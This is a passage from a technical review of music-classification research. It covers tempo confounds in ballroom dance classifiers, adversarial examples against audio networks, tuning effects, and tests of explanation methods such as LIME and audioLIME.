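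Deflation with dozens of random filters was open to the fair objection that a long enough search can find a weakness in almost any system. That objection is weaker here because there are only 12 stretches within 6% at steps of 1%, and they differ only in how they change the tempo. The 16 recordings that the system first got wrong became correct as their tempi moved towards the median for their label, while the 190 became wrong as theirs moved away from it. Sensitivity to altered sound alone would also not explain this pattern. For 12 of the Cha cha excerpts, the average change was an increase of 3.7 beats a minute, which took them to the edge of the official range for the dance, and the system then labelled most of them Tango.

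In a later test, Sturm applied 32 different stretches of up to 15% to all 206 recordings, without any search, and counted every result. The system still labelled 66% of the Waltz recordings correctly, but only about 47% of the Cha cha recordings. For every label except Waltz, most of the answers were wrong. So the system performed poorly under an ordinary change of tempo, though well above chance for some dances, and the fall to chance describes only the worst case.

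The seven simple classifiers that Sturm and Flexer trained on BALLROOM used a different description of how onsets repeat. They also failed when the tempo changed, so the problem does not depend on deep learning either.

### Rhythms made of noise

The next two experiments removed almost everything from the music except its timing. Sturm made 200 recordings, each a short burst of noise repeated at a steady rate between 50 and 260 bursts a minute. Every recording had the same rhythm, so a system that went by rhythmic pattern would have had no basis for distinguishing them.

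DeSPerF-BALLROOM gave them different labels according to their rate, often with high confidence. The rates often matched the tempi of the training recordings. For Jive, Quickstep and Tango, the system chose the label at the tempo of the dance and also at half or double that tempo. Samba matched at half the tempo only, and Cha cha and Rumba matched at double the tempo. These three adjustments had also helped the classifier based on tempo alone.

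The system's labels for the strings of noise bursts lined up with the tempi of the dances, which is good evidence that it had learned to associate rates of repetition with labels. The strings are unlike anything in the training data, and the system had to choose one of seven labels, so it could well have produced confident nonsense, but nonsense would not have lined up with the tempi.

The reason some dances match at double speed is less clear. The instruments in those recordings may mark the half-beats strongly, which would put peaks at half-beat lags in the feature curves. A Cha cha at 124 beats a minute would then appear to repeat 248 times a minute. If so, the system would be using a little rhythmic information, namely how the beats are divided, to separate dances with similar tempi.

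Sturm then added a basic form of metre by stressing every second, third or fourth burst, either by making the stressed bursts four times as large or by removing the low frequencies from the others. A stress on every third burst is the clearest property of a waltz, but it did not make the system more likely to choose Waltz. The label for a given rate usually stayed the same whether the stress fell on every second, third or fourth burst, and it was most often Cha cha. Some recordings at about the speed of a slow waltz now got the label Waltz, but the rate of the bursts still mattered much more than the grouping.

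### Tempi that force a label

If the system goes by tempo, it should be possible to force any label on any recording by playing it at the right speed. Sturm made this prediction and searched for a tempo at which the system would give all the test recordings the same label. He did not find one. He did find six narrow ranges in which every test recording of two or three dances got the same label:

| Tempo after stretching (beats a minute) | Dances | Label given to all of them |
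|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Cha cha, Rumba, Tango | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Cha cha, Jive, Tango | Tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Cha cha, Rumba | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Cha cha, Jive | Samba |
| 155.75–157 | Cha cha, Tango | Waltz |
| 229–232 | Jive, Quickstep | Cha cha |

Changing only the tempo was therefore enough to make the system label every Cha cha recording in the test set as Rumba, Tango, Waltz or Samba. All four versions kept the same rhythm, with its cowbell on each beat. As Sturm argues, this is strong evidence that the system's high precision for Cha cha does not come from recognising that rhythm.

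The table also shows that something besides tempo affected the result. The second row is unsurprising, because 130 beats a minute is a tango's tempo. But 142 beats a minute is not the official tempo of either waltz, nor is it half or double one of them. Similarly, Cha cha and Jive became Samba at 146 beats a minute, which is not the official tempo of a samba, or half or double it. And at 130 beats a minute some Rumba, Samba, Quickstep or Waltz recordings must have kept a label other than Tango, since otherwise Sturm would have found the single tempo he was looking for.

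### Using the system as a judge of composition

In the last experiment, Sturm used the system to choose among random rhythms, as he had earlier used two genre classifiers to choose among random combinations of loops. A system with a good model of Jive should pick out patterns that resemble Jive. He made the task easy by using the kick drum, snare, tom-tom and hi-hat of a typical Jive recording. Each drum had a one in four chance of sounding on each quarter of a beat over two bars, and each stroke was equally likely to be loud or soft. He fixed the metre at four beats, put a loud kick at the start of each bar, and kept the tempo between 168 and 176 beats a minute, the official range for Jive.

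Sturm generated 6,020 recordings, and the system classified 447 of them with maximum confidence. It labelled 128 of these Jive, 122 Waltz and 79 Tango, and gave the other 118 the remaining four labels. Sturm printed the scores of four random patterns and reported that he could hardly hear the rhythm that each recording supposedly represented. He got similar results for the other dances.

This part of the study is the least controlled, because Sturm judged the patterns himself and ran no listening test. Random drumming may also contain very few good Jive patterns. The count of labels is more useful. All 6,020 recordings had a Jive tempo, the same drums and the same metre, yet fewer than a third of the most confident answers were Jive. Tempo could explain the Waltz answers, since the official range for the Viennese waltz starts at 174 beats a minute, but it can't explain the Tango answers,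 since the tempo of a tango is about 128. The arrangement of the drum strokes must have changed the answers, so the system was sensitive to rhythmic patterns of some kind, though apparently not to the ones that define the dances.

### What the cue might be

Sturm concludes, with suitable caution, that the system exploits "some cue highly related to the confounding of tempo with label". He goes a little beyond the evidence when he says that it identifies rhythmic patterns as well as Clever Hans did arithmetic. The system has some information about how strokes are arranged in time, whereas Hans knew nothing of numbers.

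DeSPerF-BALLROOM's ordinary score supports the same reading. The official tempo ranges of Cha cha and Tango overlap, as do those of Rumba and Samba. A classifier that used only tempo would often confuse them, yet DeSPerF-BALLROOM made just 16 mistakes on the entire test set. Sturm hypothesizes that the system uses tempo but halves or doubles it based on something else. The network may instead store a set of templates, each with peaks at fixed lags that reflect both a dance's rhythm and its usual speed. Such a template would fit a Cha cha at 124 beats a minute but not at 131.

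The experiments don't show which of these two accounts is correct. In either case, the system would be of little use for finding a rhythm at an unfamiliar tempo. Sturm and Flexer later put the point more mildly about their own simple classifiers, writing that "at best, they are relying on at least tempo and rhythm", and we can claim little more than that for the deep network.

### Whether tempo defines the dance

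A defender of the system can reply that it should follow tempo, because tempo is part of what defines a ballroom dance. The rules prescribe it, and the makers of BALLROOM had called it one of the most important features for determining the dance.

Sturm gives four replies:

- Researchers treat rhythm and tempo as separate in practice, even though the two are closely connected. The rhythmic features that Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer designed for BALLROOM do not change with tempo.
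- The rules say which music a competition may use, not what makes a piece of music a waltz. Several recordings in BALLROOM break them.
- The objection changes the task after the fact, because the makers of the dataset wanted systems to learn rhythmic patterns.
- A system that follows tempo has little to offer a person who is looking for the rhythms of these dances or wants to compose with them.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a few exceptions do not make tempo a poor guide, and the rules are strict enough to justify much of the system's behaviour. By Sturm's own figures, every official range lies within about 4% of its midpoint. Speeding up a typical Cha cha recording by 6% makes it too fast for a Cha cha in competition and puts it within the range for Tango.

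The third reply assumes that BALLROOM's original purpose must guide later users, but they had other purposes. The last reply is the strongest because it does not depend on what the labels mean.

### The winner of the Latin contest

The explanation found for BALLROOM may not account for how Pikrakis's original system won in 2013. That system was trained on the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times the size of BALLROOM and does not seem to have a strong relationship between tempo and label. Its labels come from two dance teachers, each with more than ten years' experience, who chose recordings as typical of a genre by how people dance to them.

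Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, rebuilt the winning system with the Latin recordings and repeated the test with tempo changes. Changes of at most 6% again greatly lowered or raised its performance. They concluded that the system uses "low-level absolute time characteristics", meaning durations in seconds rather than beats.

This is puzzling at first, since tempo should not matter much where it does not predict the label. One possible explanation is that, because the lags are fixed, the network learns several templates for each genre, one for each common speed, and a stretched recording can fall between them. The system would then be fragile, but it would not be exploiting a confound in the data, so it would not meet the definition of a horse. But an unknown cue that involves exact durations could produce the same result. Sturm wrote a year later that nobody could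 yet say what the cue in the Latin dataset is. In his view, a system should not get credit for an ability it has not been shown to have. That is a sensible rule for reading contest results, but it leaves the cause unknown.

### A larger dataset from the same website

Sturm ended his study by asking whether a system would learn the rhythms or find another cue if researchers removed the confound, either by stretching the training recordings in many ways or by giving all the recordings the same tempo. A larger collection soon made such experiments easier. For *The Extended Ballroom Dataset*, Marchand and Peeters (2016) returned to the website that had supplied BALLROOM and downloaded all 4,180 excerpts it offered, in 13 classes. The sound is better than in BALLROOM, and each excerpt comes with its tempo, artist, title and album.

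They did not try to break the link between tempo and dance, and there are signs that it remains. *DLR* (2017), a paper on training a network to represent rhythm, clustered the tempi in the new dataset and found four groups, with boundaries at 112, 149 and 187 beats a minute. The official tempo range for each of BALLROOM's eight dances falls within a single group, so if the recordings keep roughly to the rules, the dance determines the tempo group. The network in that paper had to predict the group as well as the dance, so its training encouraged it to use tempo.

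The new dataset also shares 343 tracks with the old one, as Marchand and Peeters found. Sturm and Flexer trained on BALLROOM and then classified 3,484 recordings from the extended collection, so up to a tenth of the recordings they tested could already have been in BALLROOM. The effect can't be large, because even if every shared track had been classified correctly, leaving them all out would lower the accuracies by only about four points.

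Repeats within the extended dataset are a further risk. Marchand and Peeters list 248 exact repetitions, 16 cases of two excerpts from different points in the same track, 12 karaoke versions and 257 other versions of the same piece. A random split will put some of these in both the training and test sets. When Sturm and Flexer trained and tested their classifiers within the extended dataset, the nearest-neighbour ones scored 3 to 6 points higher than they had within BALLROOM. They left the cause open. More training data probably helped, but copies may have helped too, as they did for a nearest-neighbour classifier on GTZAN.

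### Features that ignore tempo

Other researchers removed tempo from the features instead of the data. The idea is to measure delays on a logarithmic scale. If a recording slows down so that every interval is 5% longer, a peak at lag l moves to 1.05 × l, and

log(1.05 × l) = log l + log 1.05.

Every peak therefore moves by the same distance, which shifts the curve without changing its shape. A further transform can then discard the shift and keep the shape. *The Modulation Scale Spectrum and its Application to Rhythm-Content Description* (Marchand and Peeters, 2014) uses this principle to build features that are almost the same for two versions of a track at different speeds.

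Marchand and Peeters developed the method further in a second paper, *Scale and shift invariant time/frequency representation using auditory statistics*. Their system averaged 96.0% recall over the classes of BALLROOM and 94.9% over those of the extended dataset. In 2016 they described these results as the state of the art. The results partly answer Sturm's question, because they show that a system with features designed to ignore tempo can reproduce the labels at least as well as one that follows it. A system can therefore do well on BALLROOM without being a horse that relies on tempo.

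It is less clear whether the system recognises rhythm. Its features also record where in the spectrum the activity takes place, which Marchand and Peeters considered important. That can help to separate a bass pattern from a cymbal pattern, but it can also reveal which instruments are playing. *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (2018) suggests how much this second cue could help. It reports results on the extended dataset for features from untrained networks. The best of these networks, with filters shaped to follow changes over time, reached 89.82%, not far below the 93.7% of a trained network. A classifier using MFCCs, which mainly describe the spectrum, reached 63.25%, so a system could apparently label most of the recordings correctly with almost no information about rhythm.

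A network's layers can also provide the same protection. *Downbeat Tracking with Tempo-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) applies this idea to finding the first beat of each bar. An ordinary network needs a separate filter for each speed at which a pattern occurs. The network in this paper learns the pattern once and uses fixed stretching operations to produce versions for different tempi, so training improves all the versions together. DeSPerF-BALLROOM had no such connection between the same rhythm at different speeds.

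### BALLROOM in 2026

Researchers still use BALLROOM to test rhythm, and recent papers do not always distinguish rhythm from tempo. *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026) compares programs that search for similar music, and it describes the dataset as being about both. One program, DEEPSIM, did better than older methods on other collections but came last on BALLROOM. The paper suggests that DEEPSIM's three-second windows are too short to contain rhythmic information. They may also be too short for an accurate measure of tempo, since three seconds of a rumba contain only about five beats, so a low score on BALLROOM, like a high one, could be due to either rhythm or tempo.

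In *MERIT*, Roy, Liang and Herremans (2026) make a stronger claim. They train three small networks on embeddings from MERT, a network pretrained on about 160,000 hours of music, to measure similarity in melody, rhythm and timbre separately. To test the rhythm network, they give it two recordings of one dance from BALLROOM and one of a different dance, and count how often it rates the two recordings of the same dance as more alike. It does so in 88.0% of cases, compared with 78.0% for the original embeddings, 67.2% for the timbre network and 55.2% for the melody network. Guessing would give 50%.

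The comparison shows that the three networks respond to different things, but not that the rhythm network measures rhythm independently of tempo. Roy and colleagues call the dances "an unusually clean rhythm-only label", but they include the range of tempi among the properties that define each dance. They also describe the instrumentation as nearly constant, which conflicts with what Sturm heard in the recordings.

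The training data have the same weakness. To teach the network to recognise a shared rhythm, Roy and colleagues took a song's drum track and had a music generator produce new pieces around it in randomly chosen styles. A piece that keeps the drum pattern will normally keep its tempo as well, while an unrelated recording will usually have a different one. The network could therefore learn to pick the right piece by tempo alone. Roy and colleagues attribute its best results on BALLROOM, for Tango and the two waltzes, to the distinctive metres of those dances. This explanation fits the waltzes, but the metre of the Tango recordings is no more distinctive than that of the other dances in two or four.

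They report no test with the tempo held fixed, although BALLROOM would allow one. The official tempi of Cha cha and Tango overlap, as do those of Rumba and Samba. If the third recording always came from the other dance in such a pair, and all three recordings had the same tempo, tempo would no longer reveal the answer. The dances would still differ in their instruments, so a good result would still need to be compared with the timbre network's.

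## Deep networks: imperceptible changes and tests of explanation methods

A researcher who tests a classifier by filtering or stretching recordings has to guess which kind of change will matter. If the classifier is a neural network, a program can calculate the change. Training already involves calculating how the output depends on each weight, and the same calculation shows how it depends on each number in the input. The program can then find a small alteration to a recording that makes the network return a chosen label. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example.

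Image recognition researchers had caused networks to mislabel pictures by making changes too small to see. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) adapted this technique to music in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*. They wanted to know whether music networks were as vulnerable to such changes, and whether training on altered recordings would make them less so.

### How small changes add up

Each unit in the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 513 inputs, every weight is 1 or −1, and each input may change by 0.01. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about

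0.01 × √513 ≈ 0.23.

If each change has the same sign as the weight it meets, nothing cancels, and the sum moves by

0.01 × 513 = 5.13.

The second set of changes is no larger than the first, but its effect is more than 20 times as great. A network with several layers computes many such sums, so it can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when someone adds a much fainter signal matched to its weights.

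### Making an adversarial recording

Kereliuk and colleagues attacked two kinds of network. One had three layers of 50 or 500 units and labelled each 46-millisecond frame separately, using the 513 values of its spectrum. The other was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input. It took 100 successive spectra at a time, or 2.35 seconds of music.

They trained the networks on GTZAN and on the first 30 seconds of each track in the Latin Music Database, the collection used in the MIREX Latin contest, and split each dataset both at random and by artist. On GTZAN, they passed the first network's internal values to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label. This system got 81% of the labels right with the random split and 49% with the fault-filtered one. A simple classifier using MFCCs did slightly better on the fault-filtered split, so the deep network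 had no advantage there. On the Latin recordings split by artist, both networks reached 63%, far above the simple classifier.

To make a network return a label y for a recording, the program works as follows:

1. Compute the spectrum of each frame, and calculate how the loss, −log P(y), depends on every value in it. P(y) is the probability that the network gives to y.
2. Move all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and set any negative values to zero.
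3. Turn the altered spectra back into sound, using the timing of the original waves, and compute the spectra of that sound.
4. If the total change is over a set limit, move the spectra part of the way back towards the original.
5. Repeat until the average probability of y reaches 0.9, or stop after 100 rounds.

The third step has no equivalent for images. Neighbouring frames overlap by half, so almost every moment of sound contributes to two spectra. If a program alters the two independently, there may be no sound that produces both. Converting the altered spectra to sound and back gives spectra that a real recording can have.

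The signal-to-noise ratio had to be at least 15 decibels, so the change could have at most about 1/32 of the energy of the music.

### What the networks did

In the first test, the program chose the target label for each recording at random. The GTZAN system fell from 49% to the level of guessing, with changes that averaged 23 decibels below the music, or 1/200 of its energy. The program computed these changes using only the network, not the random forest that made the final decision. The convolutional network fell less, from 63% to 41%.

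Kereliuk and colleagues then altered ten recordings to try to make the network assign each of the ten GTZAN labels to every recording. In 99 of the 100 cases, the network assigned the intended label with a probability of at least 0.9. The exception was the blues label for Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music". On average, the changes had about 1/480 of the energy of the music.

Kereliuk and colleagues describe the changes to the audio as "certainly perceptible", unlike those in the image studies. The distortion was very minor, though, and the pitches, rhythm, words and instruments stayed the same.

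In a third test, on the Latin recordings split by artist, the program searched for changes to the sound that would make every answer wrong, however large those changes had to be. The "trained on altered examples" rows are for networks whose training included adversarial examples.

| Network | Accuracy, original recordings | Accuracy, altered recordings | Average level of the change below the music |
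|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Frame by frame, trained on altered examples | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, trained on altered examples | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The average change had about 1/6,000 of the music's energy for the first network, but for the convolutional network it had about a ninth, which is not small. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily they fail.

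Training on altered examples lowered the networks' ordinary accuracy and gave them almost no protection. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible adversarial examples for a network to learn to resist them from a small selection. The networks also trained on weaker changes than they faced in the test, which may have contributed to the poor result. To save time, the training method changed each example in a single step, while the test used up to 100.

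### Why a fragile network need not be a horse

In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk and colleagues connect their results with Clever Hans and compare the high scores of such networks to a "Potemkin village". But they also concede that they have no idea whether the networks trained on Latin music used irrelevant characteristics of that dataset.

An adversarial example is not evidence that a network is a horse, because a horse owes its score to a confound in the data. The program constructs the change for one network and one recording, and the dataset need not contain anything like it. A network could recognise genre from instruments and rhythm in ordinary recordings and still fail when someone adds a signal designed to defeat it. Like deflation with random filters, the method searches for the worst case, but it is much better at finding one because it uses the network's gradients.

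A system can resist imperceptible changes and still be a horse. A program that measured tempo accurately and looked up the matching dance would not react to faint noise, but it would be relying on tempo rather than recognising rhythm.

Adversarial examples can suggest where to look for a confound. Kereliuk and colleagues altered the finale of a Mozart symphony so that the network labelled it reggae, and most of the visible difference was in the high frequencies. They infer that high-frequency energy strongly influences the network's decisions. Testing whether it is also a confound would require checking that it differs between the labels in GTZAN, then removing the difference and measuring how much performance drops. The fall from 81% to 49% on GTZAN under the fault-filtered split is better evidence of a confound than any of the adversarial results, though part of that fall may come from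 less varied training data.

### Tuning

A change that also occurs in real recordings, such as a shift in tuning, is easier to interpret. Musicians usually tune the A above middle C to 440 vibrations a second, but historic instruments, personal taste or a cold room can shift it by a quarter-tone or more.

To study tuning, Qin and Lerch took a network that other researchers had trained to tag songs and retrained it to recognise genre, once on GTZAN and once on 8,000 half-minute clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of the test recordings up and down by up to five semitones, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone, without changing the tempo.

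Without any shift, accuracy was 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on the other collection. The splits were random, so the GTZAN figure includes any gain from the dataset's repeated artists and recordings. Accuracy generally fell as the shifts grew, as expected, since large shifts put instruments outside their normal range and add distortion. But it also rose and fell along the way by up to about 10%, peaking at or near whole numbers of semitones.

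The waves are hard to explain except by tuning. Raising a recording by a whole semitone moves its A from 440 Hz to 466 Hz, the next note on a piano in standard tuning. Raising it by half a semitone moves the A to 453 Hz, between two notes. Distortion from the pitch-shifting software should grow with the size of the shift, not disappear at every semitone. Qin and Lerch also confirmed with the software's developers that it did not favour particular shifts.

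Qin and Lerch call tuning a confounding variable, but they did not measure whether it differs between genres in either dataset, and their own explanation does not require it to. Pop showed strong waves and jazz hardly any, and they point out that synthesisers are normally set to 440 Hz while players tune acoustic instruments themselves. The network may therefore have learned jazz from recordings in many tunings and pop from recordings in only one, so that a pop song between two notes was unfamiliar. Tuning could also work as a cue, because the same facts would make a recording tuned to exactly 440 Hz slightly more likely to be pop. A classifier given only the tuning of each recording could help to decide between these explanations, just as a decision tree given only inaudible frequencies showed that they can predict GTZAN's labels.

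When Qin and Lerch also trained the network on pitch-shifted recordings, the waves disappeared. Many developers already add pitch-shifted copies to their training data, but they usually shift them by whole semitones, which keeps the notes in standard tuning and could leave the dependence in place.

### Silencing parts of a recording

Qin and Lerch had to suspect that tuning was a cue before they could test it. Explanation methods are meant to find cues that nobody suspects, by marking the parts of a recording that led to the system's decision. Other researchers had developed one of the best known, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), for text and images. In *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to sound, named the result SLIME, and demonstrated it on systems that detect singing.

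The procedure treats the system as a closed box and uses only its outputs:

1. Divide the recording into pieces. In SLIME, these are stretches of time, bands of frequency, or rectangles that cover some of each.
2. Make many versions of the recording with different pieces silenced, and run the system on all of them.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the pieces present: g = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where z is 1 for a piece that is present and 0 for one that is silenced. Versions with fewer silenced pieces count for more in the fit.
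4. Present the pieces with the largest weights w as the explanation.

Suppose a genre system gives a song a probability of 0.90 of being country, and we divide the song into voice, banjo and drums. Three pieces make eight versions, and the outputs might be:

| Voice | Banjo | Drums | Output for "country" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.90 |
| on | on | off | 0.85 |
| on | off | on | 0.30 |
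| on | off | off | 0.25 |
| off | on | on | 0.80 |
| off | on | off | 0.75 |
| off | off | on | 0.20 |
| off | off | off | 0.15 |

Adding the banjo always raises the output by 0.60, the voice by 0.10 and the drums by 0.05. The formula is therefore g = 0.15 + 0.10 × voice + 0.60 × banjo + 0.05 × drums, and the explanation is "banjo". If the drums had the weight of 0.60, we would suspect a Clever Hans effect.

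The formula fits this example perfectly, but real systems are rarely so simple. A system might instead return 0.90 if it receives the voice, the banjo or both, and 0.10 otherwise. If all versions count equally, the best formula is then g = 0.30 + 0.40 × voice + 0.40 × banjo. It predicts an impossible 1.10 for the full song, and it suggests that silencing the banjo would lower the output by 0.40, when the output would stay at 0.90. LIME measures how well the formula fits with a fidelity score, the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for. The score is 1 in the first example and 0.67 in the second.

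The result also depends on what replaces a silenced piece. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020), by SLIME's developers and Benetos, found that the explanations for a singing detector changed with the content of the silenced regions, which could be filled with zeros, with the lowest value in the spectrogram (the picture formed by successive spectra) or with its average value. All three are reasonable ways to represent "nothing", so a developer could get different explanations of the same decision depending on which one they chose.

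### A confound planted with drums

Rectangles suit pictures better than music. Objects in a picture hide one another, but instruments sound at the same time and share frequencies, so one rectangle may contain parts of several instruments. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, therefore used instruments as the pieces. Their method, audioLIME, separates a recording into sources such as voice, drums and bass, then switches these on and off. The altered versions still sound like music, and a user can listen to the explanation. Four to six sources give only 16 to 64 combinations, so the method can try all of them. With hundreds of pieces it would have to sample combinations at random, and the explanation could change from one run to the next.

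The same team had tried the method on two tagging systems in a shorter paper, *audioLIME* (2020), and found the explanations sensible. That is weak evidence, because an explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong. For the longer paper, they built a classifier with a known fault.

In one experiment, researchers mixed separate instrument tracks into short clips and trained a network to tell guitar from piano. In the training clips, drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The network classified 99.87% of new clips correctly when they were mixed in the same way, but only 12.58%, far below chance, when the drums accompanied the piano instead. It had clearly learned to rely on the drums, which the first score did not reveal.

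Haunschmid and colleagues then ran audioLIME on the clips with the drums reversed. When the network misclassified a piano as a guitar, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important source in over 99% of cases. This held for several separation programs and for the original separate tracks. On untrained networks, its choice of source was more or less random, as it should be. Some explanation methods for images fail this check and produce convincing pictures even for untrained networks.

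The planted confound was an easy case, though, because the drums were loud, the network relied on them almost completely, and they formed a separate piece. In addition, the mistakes in that figure came from clips with drums. A network can also predict "piano" because it detects no drums, and then there is no drum part to silence.

### A smaller planted cause

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), including one of audioLIME's developers, set a harder test in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. They used adversarial changes as the planted cause. They reasoned that if an added signal flips a label, it caused the new label, and a true explanation should identify it.

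Their system was a convolutional network that detects singing in short excerpts. They trained it on 61 songs, and it was wrong about 11.5% of the time on 16 others. To explain its outputs, they divided the spectrogram of each excerpt into 20 rectangles, five along the time axis and four along the frequency axis, and ran the network on 8,192 versions of each spectrogram.

Praher and colleagues began with large changes, drawing shapes on the spectrograms of excerpts without singing until the network detected a voice. LIME marked the drawings correctly, with fairly high fidelity. They remark that one could have stopped the evaluation there and declared the method trustworthy.

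Next they computed faint adversarial changes, some on the sound wave and some on the spectrogram, and kept those that flipped the label. They ran LIME on the altered excerpts, and added only the parts of the change that lay in the highest-rated rectangles to the original excerpt. If those rectangles contained the cause, the label should flip again. For comparison, they also chose rectangles by the size of the change in them, which only the person who planted the change can know. The table gives the share of labels that flipped:

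| Change computed on | Label before and after | LIME's top three rectangles | All rectangles LIME rated positively | As many rectangles, chosen by size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wave | no singing → singing | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Sound wave | singing → no singing | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram | no singing → singing | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram | singing → no singing | 32% | 44% | 55% |

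LIME may have done poorly because the changes were spread over the whole excerpt. Praher and colleagues therefore selected cases in which the change in a single rectangle was enough to flip the label, and added only that part of the change. LIME ranked the right rectangle first in fewer than half of these cases. A random choice among 20 rectangles would be right 5% of the time, so LIME may still have done much better than chance, but a user could not have relied on it. The fidelity score would not have helped, because it was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

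These changes may not be a fair correct answer for judging explanations, because the signal that tips a decision need not be the largest contributor to the output. The detector reports singing when its output is above 0.51. If the added signal raises an excerpt's output from 0.45 to 0.55, it changes the decision. But a violin elsewhere in the excerpt might account for 0.30 of the 0.55, and an accurate explanation would then put the violin first. LIME also silences everything in a rectangle, including what was there before the change, so its weights do not measure the effect of the added signal alone. Some of the mismatched explanations may therefore correctly show what contributes to the output, rather than what changed the decision.

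The result is still discouraging for someone looking for a confound. Inaudible rumble in a genre dataset resembles the faint signal more than the drums, because it is weak and occurs alongside everything else. Such a cue could determine many labels without ever appearing among the top three pieces.

### More methods and more networks

In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 13 explanation methods and five image networks. LIME did best when the pieces followed the outlines of objects. Its top three pieces flipped between 38% and 69% of the labels, depending on the network, compared with 14% to 41% for rectangles. Rectangles may therefore be part of the problem with sound too. But there were also fewer outlined pieces, about 11 per image instead of 16, so three of them covered more of the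 image.

On images, the methods roughly matched or beat selecting regions by the size of the change. On sound, LIME did worse than this baseline for almost any number of rectangles. Performance on images is therefore a poor guide to performance on music, and Hoedt and colleagues advise researchers to compare several methods and test them on cases where the cause has been planted.

Other work combines explanation methods instead of comparing them. *Explainable detection of machine generated music and early systematic evaluation* found that single methods gave highly variable results on spectrograms, and kept only the regions that several methods rated highly. This removes errors peculiar to one method, but not errors that the methods share. *LMAC-TD* (2024) makes explanations more pleasant to hear by adding a source-separation network that turns a classifier's internal values into clearer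 sound. Clearer sound makes an explanation easier to judge, and perhaps easier to believe, but does not affect whether it is true.

Someone can also deliberately make an explanation misleading. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) showed that small changes to a recording can substantially alter the explanation of a detector's decision without changing the decision.

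### Cues that no single piece contains

Even if these methods were perfectly accurate, they would miss some of the confounds found so far. Silencing pieces of a recording can reveal a cue only if the cue lies in one of those pieces. All the instruments in a dance band play at the same tempo, so tempo can't be removed as a separate piece. For a classifier that follows tempo, audioLIME might well identify the drums as important because they mark the beat most clearly, but it might do the same for a classifier that recognises rhythm. Equalisation across a whole album affects every source, so silencing one source would not isolate it. The band below 20 Hz could be a separate piece, but only if the researcher had thought to make it one.

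Haunschmid and colleagues ran into this limit with MusiCNN, the network trained to predict song tags. They analysed 478 snippets from six songs that it had tagged as hip-hop, and found that the voice contributed most to the tag. They took this as a reason to trust the network more, but admitted that audioLIME cannot show which aspect of the voice matters. It could be the rhythm of rapping, which is relevant to hip-hop, or the way studios tend to record and process rappers' voices, which is closer to a producer effect.

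Other methods look for properties inside the network instead of pieces of the recording. In concept-based explanation, a researcher collects recordings that share a property, such as a fast tempo, and finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other recordings. The researcher can then calculate how the output changes along that direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these internal values using only a few of its many units at a time. The researcher doesn't have to list properties in advance, but still has to work out what each unit responds to.

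Tempo and equalisation could both appear as such directions or units. Finding one for tempo would not show that the classifier relies on tempo, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its labels. Researchers could also test these methods by adapting the drum experiment. They would train one classifier on recordings in which tempo correlates with the label and another on recordings in which it does not, then check whether the method distinguishes the two classifiers.

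## Instrument and mood models that change with the collection or the file format

Researchers rarely record the music in a dataset themselves. They copy CDs, download clips from a website or ask volunteers for files, and each source leaves marks on the sound. One mark comes from the codec, the program that compresses audio into a format such as MP3. Many codecs save space by discarding sound that listeners are unlikely to miss, often at the highest frequencies. They discard more at low bit rates, which allow fewer bits per second of music. Collections also differ in loudness, in reverberation and in where the excerpts start and end. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the example of FMA, a dataset that stands out less for its genres than for its production, because most of the music comes from independent artists and some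 is live.

These marks can mislead a classifier in two ways. If all the jazz in a dataset comes from CDs and all the hip hop from low-quality downloads, a classifier can separate the two by the missing high frequencies, and one that does so is a horse. If all the recordings are low-quality downloads, the missing frequencies don't help to separate the labels, so there is no confound. But the classifier may still fail on CDs, because it learned its boundaries from sound without high frequencies. A test on a second collection can expose either fault, but a low score doesn't show which one caused it.

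### Genre models on other people's recordings

Bogdanov, Porter and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-collection evaluation for music classification tasks*, ran such a test on hundreds of thousands of recordings. They used AcousticBrainz, a public database that Porter, Bogdanov and colleagues (2015) introduced. Volunteers could not legally share their music, so they ran a supplied program on their own files and uploaded only the resulting features, with an identifier for each recording. The database's classifiers then used these features to predict genre, mood and other descriptions. AcousticBrainz stopped collecting data in 2022.

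Bogdanov and colleagues tested five genre models, each based on a different dataset. Three were already available in AcousticBrainz, and the researchers built the other two. They took the correct answers from last.fm users' tags, which they grouped into 16 broad genres and matched with each model's labels. They left out recordings by artists known to be in a model's training data, so familiar artists should have given little help. The table gives normalised accuracies, in percent, for the 242,000 to 292,000 recordings per model that had a single genre and a matching label in the model.

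| Training dataset | Recordings | Cross-validation | AcousticBrainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | 1,000 | 75.7 | 13.0 |
| Dortmund (from an online music community) | 1,886 | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Rosamerica (chosen by a musicologist) | 400 | 87.6 | 52.5 |
| Allmusic (labels from a music guide) | 2,266 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
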